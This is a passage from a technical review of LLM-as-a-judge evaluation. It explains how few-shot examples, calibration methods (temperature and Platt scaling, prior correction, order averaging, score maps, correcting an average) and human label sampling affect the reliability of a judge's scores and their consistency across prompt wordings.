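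The study concludes that earlier scores compromise the judge's independence. But those scores were for the same work the judge was scoring. A few-shot example shows the score of an unrelated text, which is a weaker hint, so its effect could be smaller.

### Which examples

Examples produce the largest measured gains when the judge decides whether a document is relevant to a search query. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) had people judge the top results for each query and used some of those results as examples. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, then judged the remaining documents. The table gives F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a judge finds more of the documents people called relevant and includes fewer others.

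| Examples | DL-19 (short passages) | DL-20 (short passages) | TREC-8 (long documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 1, chosen at random | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 3, chosen at random | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1, relevant | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 3, relevant | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

One example provided most of the gain, and one relevant example did better than three random ones. Otero and Parapar argue that relevant documents show most clearly what a query is meant to find. Majority-label bias may also contribute, because a prompt whose only label is "relevant" could push the judge towards that answer. F1 also doesn't count correct rejections.

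The average also hides differences between individual examples. Otero and Parapar ran the one-example test ten times on DL-19 with a different random example each time, and F1 varied substantially for many queries.

Much of the gain probably comes from telling the judge what the searcher wanted. Each TREC-8 query has a human-written description of what counts as relevant. Giving the judge that description, with no examples, produced an F1 of 0.77, the same as with the best single example. This may explain why examples help less with summaries, where the criterion is the same for every text and the instructions already state it.

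McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2025) had earlier compared seven ways of choosing examples for relevance judgements, also with a small Llama model. According to *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026), McKechnie and colleagues recommended using many examples from the same query.

Otero and Parapar's results support using many examples only for short passages. On DL-20, F1 reached 0.88 when the prompt included every document that people had judged for the query, although the score without examples was also slightly higher in that comparison. On TREC-8, including every relevant document lowered F1 to 0.65, probably because a small model could not use so many long documents well.

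Saha and colleagues show how examples can change what a judge does and how well it does it. They asked models to copy out the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles and compared the results with passages that people had highlighted. Every prompt had six examples from other queries.

When the examples came from longer articles, GPT-4.1 mini found 81% of the text that people had highlighted in one collection, compared with 67% to 72% when the examples came from shorter articles. But slightly less of the text it copied was relevant, 58% compared with 61% to 62%.

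Saha and colleagues then tested GPT-4o mini on articles where two other models had done badly. When the examples came from queries for which only a small part of each article is usually relevant, 34% of the text the model copied matched the human highlights. When they came from queries for which a large part is usually relevant, 16% did. The model may have learned to look for short relevant passages, as Saha and colleagues suggest, or to copy less. This experiment doesn't show how examples affect yes-or-no relevance verdicts, because the prompts for those had no examples.

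Some designers choose examples that cover a range of scores. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) grouped human-rated stories by score and took representative ones from the groups. This should limit majority-label bias, since no single grade is likely to dominate the prompt.

Another approach is to choose new examples for each text. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, used a judge to measure whether chatbots keep to an assigned personality, such as "cold" or "sarcastic", over a long conversation. For each reply being scored, the prompt included three other replies that humans had rated, matched on personality, subject and stage of the conversation. The judge's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.88 or more on four of five measures, but at only 0.54 on how human-like the chatbot seemed. The researchers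 did not test the judge without examples, so it isn't clear how much the examples helped.

Matching can also bias the scores. If a judge's scores move towards those of the examples it sees, a "cold" reply would get a lower empathy score partly because the examples beside it have low empathy scores. The judge would then exaggerate the differences between personalities that the study was meant to measure. Using the same examples for every reply would avoid this, but the examples would be less similar to the reply being scored.

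### The order of the examples

Order is the least tested of the three choices. The large swings Zhao and colleagues measured were in GPT-3. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* also reports that the order of the examples affects results when GPT-4o is the judge. No study appears to have isolated the effect of order on a current judge. Newer models may be much less sensitive because they are extensively trained to follow instructions, but that is a guess.

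Three examples have only six possible orders, so a designer could test the effect of order by having the judge grade the same texts with each one, repeating each order to measure how much the judge varies when nothing changes. Comparing the average scores as well as the changed verdicts would show whether grades move towards the grade of the last example.

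## What calibration means and what each kind corrects

Researchers use the word "calibration" for several different operations, and evidence that one of them works doesn't carry over to the others.

### Matching confidence to accuracy

In statistics, calibration means that a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge gives 100 verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be correct. A verdict is correct if it matches the label, which can come from an answer key or a panel of people.

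LLM judges tend to be overconfident, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025). A designer who accepts an overconfident judge's confident verdicts and sends only the rest to people will therefore accept too many wrong verdicts.

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

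*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied expected calibration error (ECE) and four other measures to 14 judges. ECE alone can be misleading. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that reports a 70% chance for every answer has an ECE of zero, but it can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), is 0.21 for that judge and 0 for a perfect one.

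Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce overconfidence. It works on the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the stated probability:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

The designer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled verdicts. With T = 2, the correction takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. The correction never moves a probability across 50%, so every yes-or-no verdict stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this one-number correction often worked better than more complex ones on the neural networks of its time.

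Platt scaling adds a shift:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The shift can change verdicts. With a = 1 and b = −1, a 60% probability of YES becomes 36%, so the verdict changes to NO. But if a is positive, the correction never changes which of two judged answers has the higher probability of YES.

A correction fitted on one task may not suit another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, moved corrections between eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarising, using mostly small open judges. Platt scaling fitted on a different task did harm in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted to just 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. The two methods also use different formulas, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

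Temperature and Platt scaling use only the judge's stated probability, so two verdicts with the same probability always get the same correction. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) removes this limit for pairwise comparisons by also using features of the texts, such as which answer is longer. The goal is confidence that matches human preferences within many groups of pairs at once, including groups that nobody named in advance.

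Suppose a judge gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being better, but people prefer the longer answer in only 45% of such pairs. A correction that accounts for length can lower the 60% to 45%, which reverses the verdict, without changing a 60% verdict for a shorter answer. The correction has to be fitted to human preferences, and it can only fix errors that follow a pattern in the features it uses.

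### Correcting the score prior

A judge's score prior is how often it gives each score across all items, whatever the item. If a judge gives most summaries a 4 and people give most of them a 3, their priors differ. Prior correction multiplies the judge's probability for each score by a weight, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

weight for score s = target prior of s / judge's prior of s

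Designers can estimate both priors in several ways, most of which need no human labels.

Contextual calibration, from Zhao and colleagues' 2021 study of GPT-3, estimates the judge's prior from a content-free input. They gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive example review, then asked it to classify the text "N/A". GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, when a neutral answer would have been 50%. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide each later probability by the one for the content-free input, which makes the target prior uniform. A review with a 60% chance of being positive drops to 48%, because the prompt alone had produced more than 60%. They compare this to zeroing a weighing scale and say that its goal differs from matching confidence to accuracy.

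In practice, the method averages over three such inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a missing word. It takes a few extra calls per prompt, and each new prompt needs a new estimate.

Contextual calibration only works if the content-free input is neutral. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found a task where it wasn't. The model had to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and when "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, it favoured yes, probably because the two strings matched. Contextual calibration then shifted the model's predictions on real inputs too far towards no, and the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, fell from 81.2% to 56.9%.

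Scoring text quality has a similar problem. A judge that gives an empty summary a 1 for coherence is arguably right, but contextual calibration would treat that 1 as bias and make the judge less likely to give a 1 to anything.

Batch calibration estimates the judge's prior by averaging its predictions over a batch of real items instead of using artificial inputs, and again makes the target uniform. Zhou and colleagues subtract the batch's average log-probability for each answer, which is equivalent to dividing by an average probability. About ten unlabelled items were enough, and the method needs no extra calls because the judge processes those items anyway. In their 2023 experiments, it raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy on 13 classification tasks from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%.

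The uniform target is reasonable when the correct answers are about equally common, but grades are often unevenly distributed. For example, people gave most SummEval summaries a 5 for consistency. A judge that also gave mostly 5s would be right, but batch calibration would treat its 5s as bias. Zhou and colleagues offer a version with adjustable strength, though choosing the strength requires labelled data.

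Liu and colleagues replace the uniform target with the human prior, which is how often human raters give each score overall. Calculating it requires some human ratings, but they don't have to be matched to particular texts. In pairwise comparison, a uniform target is safe if the two texts appear in random order, because the better one is then equally likely to come first or second.

A recent alternative is to estimate a judge's bias toward certain scores by asking it for random numbers. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) request a random integer on the scoring scale in ten different wordings. If a model picks 4 more often than chance, they lower the probability of 4 when it acts as a judge. In one version, they put the task's instructions before the request, since the bias may depend on the task. Estimating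 the bias needs no labels, but they use labelled items to set the strength of the correction.

### A worked example on a three-point scale

Suppose an LLM judge and a panel of people grade the same texts from 1 to 3. The judge's prior is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so it gives 60% of the texts a 3, while the human prior is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). For one text, the judge's probabilities equal its prior.

| Score | Judge's prior | Human prior | Weight | Judge's probability for this text | Corrected probability |
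|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4/3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The corrected probabilities already add up to 1. The correction lowers the text's average score from 2.5 (0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) to 1.8 (0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3).

If the judge gives a text a 3 with certainty, the probabilities are (0, 0, 1). Multiplying by the weights gives (0, 0, 1/3), and rescaling turns that back into (0, 0, 1), so the score stays at 3. A near-certain score also changes little. A text with a 99% chance of a 3 and a 1% chance of a 2 only drops from 2.99 to 2.96.

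This correction therefore doesn't work on confident errors. If people would give the second text a 1, no choice of weights can fix the judge's score, because only the weight for 3 multiplies a nonzero probability.

The same limit applies to the whole collection. If the judge were certain about every text, the correction would change no grades, even though the priors would differ as much as before. 60% of the texts would still get a 3, and the average would stay at 2.5 instead of falling to the human 1.8. The designer has the same problem with a judge that outputs only a grade, without probabilities, unless repeated runs give different grades.

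Asking a judge to reason before it answers can make this worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that written reasoning concentrates a judge's probabilities on fewer scores, which leaves less uncertainty for a prior correction to use.

Prior correction can also change the order of texts. Suppose the judge gives a third text a 2 with certainty. The correction leaves that score at 2 but lowers the first text's score from 2.5 to 1.8, so the third text moves from below the first to above it. The new order may or may not be closer to the human ranking.

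In Asato and colleagues' tests on the coherence of SummEval summaries, contextual calibration raised the rank correlation between Gemma 2 9B's scores and the human scores from 0.32 to 0.42, but a correction that used the human prior lowered Qwen2.5 14B's correlation from 0.46 to 0.31. Across five small open judges, the average correlation was 0.34 without correction, 0.37 with contextual calibration, 0.32 with the human prior and 0.38 with the random-number method when the prompt included the task.

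### Averaging both orders of a pair

Order averaging corrects for position bias by running each pair in both orders and averaging the results:

score of A = ½ × (score of A when first + score of A when second)

Suppose text A deserves a score of 7 and text B deserves 7.5, but the judge adds a point to whichever comes first. A wins 8 to 7.5 when A is first, and B wins 8.5 to 7 when B is first. Averaging the scores over both orders gives A 7.5 and B 8, so B correctly wins by half a point. If the judge only writes "A" or "B", the two verdicts conflict, and averaging them removes the bias but leaves a tie that doesn't show which text was better.

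*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for LLM judges as balanced position calibration. In the paper's experiment, GPT-4 compared the answers of two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to 80 questions. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the result on 46.3% of the questions. When Vicuna faced a clearly weaker chatbot, only 5% of the results changed, probably because the difference in quality outweighed the position bias.

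Order averaging improved agreement with people less than those figures might suggest. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict of three human annotators 60.9% of the time when it generated six scored explanations per question in one order, and 62.5% when it generated three in each order, which costs the same. The gain amounts to little more than one of the 80 questions. ChatGPT's agreement, which started lower, rose from 55.6% to 58.7%, and its position bias was stronger than GPT-4's.

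These are results for 2023 models, and Norman and colleagues found almost no position bias in some newer judges.

Order averaging needs no labels. Like prior correction, it can't fix an error the judge makes firmly. A judge that prefers the longer answer in both orders will still prefer it after averaging.

### Mapping judge scores to human scores

A score map is a function that estimates the human score from a judge's score. The designer usually fits it to items that have both scores. It uses only the judge's score, so it can change even a grade that the judge gave with certainty. If people give an average of 2.2 to the texts that a judge grades 3, a map can change every 3 to 2.2, but this also changes the grade of any text that people would have graded 3.

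The simplest map is affine, which means a straight line:

estimated human score = α + β × judge's score

The usual fit picks the α and β that minimise the squared error. For Judge X in the earlier table, which always scored one point too high, α is −1 and β is 1, and the error disappears. Judge Y's scores had no relation to the human ones, so β is 0 and the line gives all five summaries the human average of 3.4. This lowers Judge Y's mean absolute error from 0.32 to 0.24, although the scores no longer distinguish between the summaries. A lower error after calibration therefore doesn't prove that the scores have become more informative.

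*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) treats a β below about 0.3 as a sign that no correction will fix the judge. That threshold is only a rough guide, because β also depends on how widely the judge spreads its scores. A judge that ranks texts correctly but exaggerates the differences between them will also have a low β.

Isotonic regression can use any map, straight or not, that never goes down as the judge's score goes up, and it picks the one with the smallest squared error. Suppose the judge gave equal numbers of texts a 2 and a 3, and people's ratings averaged 2.4 for the first group and 2.0 for the second. Keeping these averages would make the map go down, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and maps both scores to 2.2.

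Quantile matching sends each judge score to the human score at the same percentile:

estimated human score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(judge's score))

F_J is the share of the judge's scores at or below a given value. F_H⁻¹ returns the human score at a given percentile. If 60% of the judge's scores are at or below 4.5, and 60% of the human scores are at or below 3.8, then a judge score of 4.5 becomes 3.8.

Fitting this map requires only the two sets of scores, not a record of which human score belongs to which text. That makes the data easier to collect, but the map can't detect a judge whose ranking is wrong. Judge Y gave the same five scores as the human panel but to the wrong summaries, and quantile matching would leave all five unchanged.

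Quantile matching reproduces the human distribution almost exactly when scores are fine-grained, but it may not on coarse scales. In the three-point example, it maps the judge's 1s and 2s to 1 and its 3s to 3. This produces 40% 1s and 60% 3s, while people gave 40% 1s, 40% 2s and 20% 3s. Every text the judge graded 3 gets the same new score, so the method can't split those texts between 2 and 3.

Isotonic regression and quantile matching are order-preserving, so they never place a lower-scored text above a higher-scored one, although they can create ties. An affine map is also order-preserving unless β is negative. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compares order-preserving calibration to temperature scaling, which changes a model's confidence but not its accuracy.

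How much human data a map needs depends on its shape. Morandi suggests 50 to 100 texts scored by both humans and the judge for a straight line, and at least 1,000 for a flexible curve learned by a small neural network. These texts should be representative of those the judge will grade. Subasic and colleagues define each map for one model with one prompt, so a designer who rewords the prompt has to refit the map or assume that the old one still applies.

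### Correcting a reported average

Many studies need only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. A designer can correct that figure without changing any single verdict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

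Sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The designer estimates both from a sample of answers that people have also marked. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 marked answers are enough to make the 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference is a related method that also works for numerical scores. It adds the average gap between human and judge on the marked sample to the judge's average on all the items:

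corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the marked sample

The screening formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the marked sample as in the full set, even if the share of correct answers differs. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average gap is the same, which may not hold if that share differs.

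### Changing the prompt

Some papers use "calibration" for changing the prompt itself. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, have GPT-4 draft scoring criteria from examples with expert scores, then keep the criteria under which its own scores correlate best with the experts'. In formula form, with C for the criteria:

chosen C = the C that maximises correlation(judge's scores under C, expert scores)

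Lail and Markham call the scored example in their prompt "calibration context." Wang and colleagues use "multiple evidence calibration" to mean asking the judge several times to explain itself before scoring, then averaging the scores.

These methods change the judge's prompt and collect new scores instead of adjusting the existing ones. The new scores can differ from the old ones in any way, including their order, so a prompt change can improve agreement with people more than an order-preserving map can, but it can also do more harm. The judge may still be just as sensitive to further rewording of the chosen prompt.

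### The five kinds compared

The last column assumes the standard form of each method. CaLLM, for example, can change verdicts and rankings because it uses more than the judge's stated probability.

| Kind of calibration | Input needed | What changes | What cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability calibration | Verdicts marked right or wrong | The judge's stated confidence, and with Platt scaling some verdicts | Which of two answers has the higher probability |
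| Prior correction and order averaging | The judge's probabilities on a content-free input or a batch, or a second run in the other order; human score frequencies if the target isn't uniform | Scores on items where the judge is unsure or contradicts itself, and sometimes the ranking | A score given with certainty, or a preference that is the same in both orders |
| Score map | Items with both human and judge scores; for quantile matching, the two sets of scores without pairing | The scores, their average and their spread | The order of the items, apart from new ties |
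| Correction of an average | A sample of items that people have also marked | The reported average | Any single verdict |
| Prompt rewriting | Items with human scores, to choose between prompts | Any score, and the ranking | The model's weights |

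## Whether calibration makes different prompts give the same result

If people rate a sample of the texts, calibration can give two prompts the same average score, apart from sampling error. It usually can't make their scores match on every text unless it also erases real differences between texts.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a judge marks chatbot answers as pass or fail. Write θ for the share of good answers, meaning those that people would pass, q1 for the judge's sensitivity (good answers passed) and q0 for its specificity (bad answers failed). The judge passes most of the good answers and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

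observed pass rate = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the screening formula that Lee and colleagues use:

θ = (observed pass rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The formula requires q0 + q1 to exceed 1, meaning the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. At exactly 1, it passes both equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about quality.

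Suppose a designer tries a lenient and a strict prompt on the same answers, half of which are good.

| | Prompt A (lenient) | Prompt B (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed (q1) | 95% | 80% |
| Bad answers failed (q0) | 60% | 90% |
| Reported pass rate | 67.5% | 45% |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.275 / 0.55 = 50% | 0.35 / 0.70 = 50% |

The correction removes the 22.5-point gap between the two prompts' averages but does not change any verdict. Prompt A still passes 95% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, compared with 80% and 10% for the other prompt, so the two disagree on at least 22.5% of the answers.

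Even a judge that usually agrees with people needs the correction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can still be 10 points too high or too low on average. If one prompt's only mistakes were passing bad answers and another's were failing good ones, the two could report pass rates of 60% and 40% for the same answers.

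### What the correction needs

Each prompt needs its own q1 and q0. Correcting prompt B's 45% with prompt A's rates would give 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%, and the gap between the prompts would grow to 41 points. The designer can estimate a new prompt's rates by running it on answers that people have already marked, because their marks don't depend on the judge's prompt.

The judge's error rates must also be the same on the marked sample as on the other answers, but the share of good answers can differ. Suppose 75% of the marked answers are good, but only 50% of the full set. The formula above still gives 50% for both prompts, but prediction-powered inference gives 61.25% for prompt A and 57.5% for prompt B. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, only the screening formula stayed unbiased as the share of good answers in the marked sample changed.

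A judge's error rates can change if, for example, it is more lenient towards long answers and the new answers are longer. In that case, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for short and long answers. The same problem arises when a designer compares several chatbots, because a judge may be more lenient towards one than another. The designer may then need a separate marked sample for each chatbot.

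The marked sample also has to be large enough. When the judge has assessed a very large number of answers, almost all the uncertainty comes from q1 and q0:

variance of the corrected rate = [(1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good answers in the marked sample. With 100 of each, the 95% margin of error is about 9.6 points for prompt A and 7.0 for prompt B, so the two prompts could still give noticeably different figures in a single study.

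Averaging the 200 human marks without a judge would give a margin of 6.9 points, so neither prompt improves on the human marks alone. The formula uses those marks only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the marked answers people passed. This protects the estimate when the marked sample has a different mix of good and bad answers from the full set, but wastes information when the mix is the same. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than about 85% of the time before this method can be more precise than human marks alone.

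Correcting grades on a longer scale takes more data. A five-point scale requires 25 rates, which show how often the judge gives each grade to texts that people put at each point on the scale. Lee and colleagues simulated grading 1,000 papers on a six-grade scale, where 250 papers truly deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave that grade to 312 on average, and a correction based on 200 marked papers reduced this to 265. But the corrected counts varied more between simulations, and the count for "weak reject" was about as far off after correction as before.

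### Results with real judges

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by users who compared answers from two anonymous chatbots. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge the same pairs and used 10% of the human votes to estimate its error rates. Across 100 random splits of the data, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six chatbots. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

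They also measured how often the estimated win rates put all six chatbots in the same order as the human votes.

| Judge | Human votes used for the correction | Correct order without correction | Correct order with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction made GPT-4.1's ranking worse when it used only 10% of the votes. The ranking was already mostly right, and the small sample added more noise than the correction removed. With 40% of the votes, the correction improved the ranking.

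None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to make the corrected average more precise than human votes alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another collection of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

These experiments vary the judge but not its prompt. The formula applies to a judge with a new prompt just as it does to any other judge, so the results should carry over to different prompts, but the experiments don't test this directly.

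### How many human ratings a judge can save

A designer can combine human and judge ratings more efficiently when people rate a random sample of the texts being evaluated. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes a two-stage design in which the judge rates all the texts and people then rate a random subset. The estimate uses the judge's ratings to predict the human rating of every text, then corrects the average prediction using the prediction errors on the subset.

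The estimate is valid even if the judge predicts badly, because the designer controls which texts people rate. A worse prompt makes the estimate less precise or more expensive to obtain, but doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

The number of human ratings depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. Let n* be the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge, and N the number of texts the judge rates. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human ratings needed with the judge:

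n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

If a study would otherwise need 200 human ratings, a judge with an R² of 0.7 that rates 2,000 texts reduces that number to 65. Having the judge rate more texts barely helps, because the number of human ratings can't fall below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. A judge whose scores correlate with people's at 0.55, as Narayanan's did on average with the SummEval experts, has an R² of about 0.30. With that judge, the study would still need 144 human ratings.

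*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb, that the saving is roughly R², and finds its formulas less accurate with fewer than 20 human labels. The designer also has to estimate R² in a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, they will collect too few human ratings.

Human ratings are most useful where the judge is weakest. Suppose the judge rates 1,000 texts, with an R² of 0.8 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half. Kim calculates that 94 human ratings, about two-thirds of them on the harder half, are as good as 200 human ratings without a judge. An even split would take about 101, so focusing on the harder half saves only about seven more ratings.

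Dorner and colleagues prove that R² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates, so no correction can save more than half of the human labels. The proof covers pass-or-fail verdicts from a judge that is right at least half the time.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90% of its answers. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model does. If all the judge's mistakes are correct answers marked wrong, then half the answers it marks wrong are correct, and R² is 0.44.

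In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench, pass-or-fail verdicts could save more than half of the labels only when strong judges evaluated a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped somewhat, and Llama 3.1 405B could then save slightly more than half when it evaluated Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate.

The judges in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof applies to any judge, old or new, that has no advantage over the model it judges. The saving can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as when the judge has the official solution. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could save up to three-quarters of the labels.

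Human ratings remain necessary even with a good judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses a judge's predictions to make the estimated ranks of models more precise, which reduces the number of human comparisons needed. But a designer could gradually stop collecting human comparisons only if the judge were perfect.

### Why score maps can't make every verdict agree

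Correcting an average doesn't help a designer who needs to act on individual scores. For that, the designer could fit a separate score map for each prompt and try to make the mapped scores match. Suppose a judge scores four texts from 1 to 5 under two wordings:

| Text | Score under wording A | Score under wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Text 1 is easy to fix, because the maps can turn A's 2 and B's 1 into the same number. Wording B gives both text 2 and text 3 a 3, so A's map has to merge its scores for them, 3 and 4. Wording A gives both text 3 and text 4 a 4, so B's map has to merge 3 and 4 as well. Texts 2, 3 and 4 then all get the same score, although both wordings placed text 4 above text 2.

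Score maps lose no information when scores under one wording are always one point lower, because each score under wording A then matches exactly one score under wording B. When rewording changes the scores of some texts but not others, full agreement can require merging grades. If every grade has a text that keeps it under both wordings, and at least one text moves between each pair of neighbouring grades, the maps can agree on every text only by giving them all the same score. In JudgeSense, most of the coherence grades that changed moved by one point, so complete agreement on a large collection would probably require merging most of the scale.

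In JudgeSense, reducing the five coherence grades to two made the effect of prompt wording smaller, but texts near the boundary still switched grades when the prompt was reworded.

Finer scores, such as 3.4, don't remove the conflict if the maps preserve order. When wording A scores one text above another and wording B reverses their order, the mapped scores can match only if the two texts tie. Maps that don't preserve order could avoid the tie, but they would have to fit the quirks of those texts and would be unlikely to work on new ones.

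### What prior correction did to the spread across prompts

Prior correction uses the judge's probabilities as well as its final score, so it can separate texts that received the same score. It can also remove a prompt's effect completely if the prompt multiplies the odds of an answer by the same factor for every text. For example, if a rewording doubles the odds of YES for every text, it also doubles them for the content-free input "N/A", so dividing by that input's odds cancels the change. If the rewording raises the odds of YES only for long texts, the odds for "N/A" stay the same and the correction doesn't remove the effect.

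In the early experiments, prior correction often, but not always, made accuracy more stable. Zhao and colleagues gave the largest version of GPT-3 five sets of four examples for sorting news stories by topic. Contextual calibration raised its average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across the sets from 10.9 points to 1.3. But for a smaller GPT-3 sorting questions by type, the standard deviation rose from 11.5 to 13.2. Calibration also reduced the spread in accuracy across 15 prompt formats for film reviews. Zhao and colleagues concluded that calibration reduces but doesn't eliminate the need to engineer prompts.

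Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with five different examples for each task. Batch calibration reduced the standard deviation of PaLM 2-S's accuracy on 10 of 13 tasks. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation fell from 8.0 points to 2.8 with batch calibration but rose to 11.3 with contextual calibration.

An increase in standard deviation isn't always a bad sign. On a task about word meanings, batch calibration raised it from 0.6 to 2.1 points but also raised accuracy from 51% to 61%. The uncalibrated model was stable because it did little better than guessing with every example.

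These studies measured accuracy on classification tasks, so they don't show how often two prompts gave the same verdict on the same text. They tested GPT-3 and PaLM 2. Calibration may help a current judge less if it assigns most of its scores a probability near 1, because prior correction barely changes those scores.

### Limiting sensitivity by shrinking the scores

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a way to limit how much a judge's scores move when something irrelevant changes, such as the formatting of an answer. The method first measures how far the scores move, then pulls them all towards a central value and adds random noise. This guarantees that, with a chosen probability, the same kind of change will move the adjusted scores by no more than a set amount. The method needs no human labels.

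The shrinking does most of the work:

new score = a × old score + (1 − a) × centre

With a = 0.1, an unwanted change of half a point shrinks to 0.05. But a real difference of one point between two texts shrinks to 0.1, so the unwanted change is still half as large as the real difference. Setting a to 0 would satisfy any limit, because every text would get the same score. Adding separate noise to two sets of scores tends to push them further apart, so the noise doesn't help to meet the limit, and the theorem sets a maximum size for it but no minimum.

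Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions. After the adjustment, each judge's rankings correlated with its original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99. These correlations measure how much of the original ranking survived, but not whether the rankings matched human preferences. It is also unclear how strict the guarantee is, because the paper gives the limit as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another.

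The formatting test changed the answers but not the judge's instructions. A designer could apply the same method to reworded instructions by measuring how much the rewording changes the scores. The guarantee would then cover the kinds of rewording tested and any others that change the scores no more than those do.

### Averaging over several prompts

Instead of adjusting one prompt's scores, a designer can run several wordings of the prompt and average their scores. If each wording shifts a text's score by an independent random amount, averaging four wordings halves the typical shift but takes four times as many model calls. Similar wordings help less because they tend to shift scores in the same direction. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the wordings share.

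For pass-or-fail verdicts, a majority vote across prompt wordings helps most with answers on which most wordings already agree. Suppose 90% of reasonable wordings would pass an answer. Two designers who each picked one wording at random would reach the same verdict 82% of the time. If each took a majority vote of five wordings, they would agree 98% of the time. For an answer that only 60% of wordings would pass, agreement would rise only from 52% to 57%.

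*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) classifies prompt averaging as a heuristic because it doesn't model how unreliable the judge is. The paper's own method accounts for the rates at which the judge passes good and bad answers in its estimate. A designer can combine the two approaches by treating the majority vote of five prompt wordings as a single judge, measuring its q1 and q0 on marked answers, and correcting its pass rate with the formula above.

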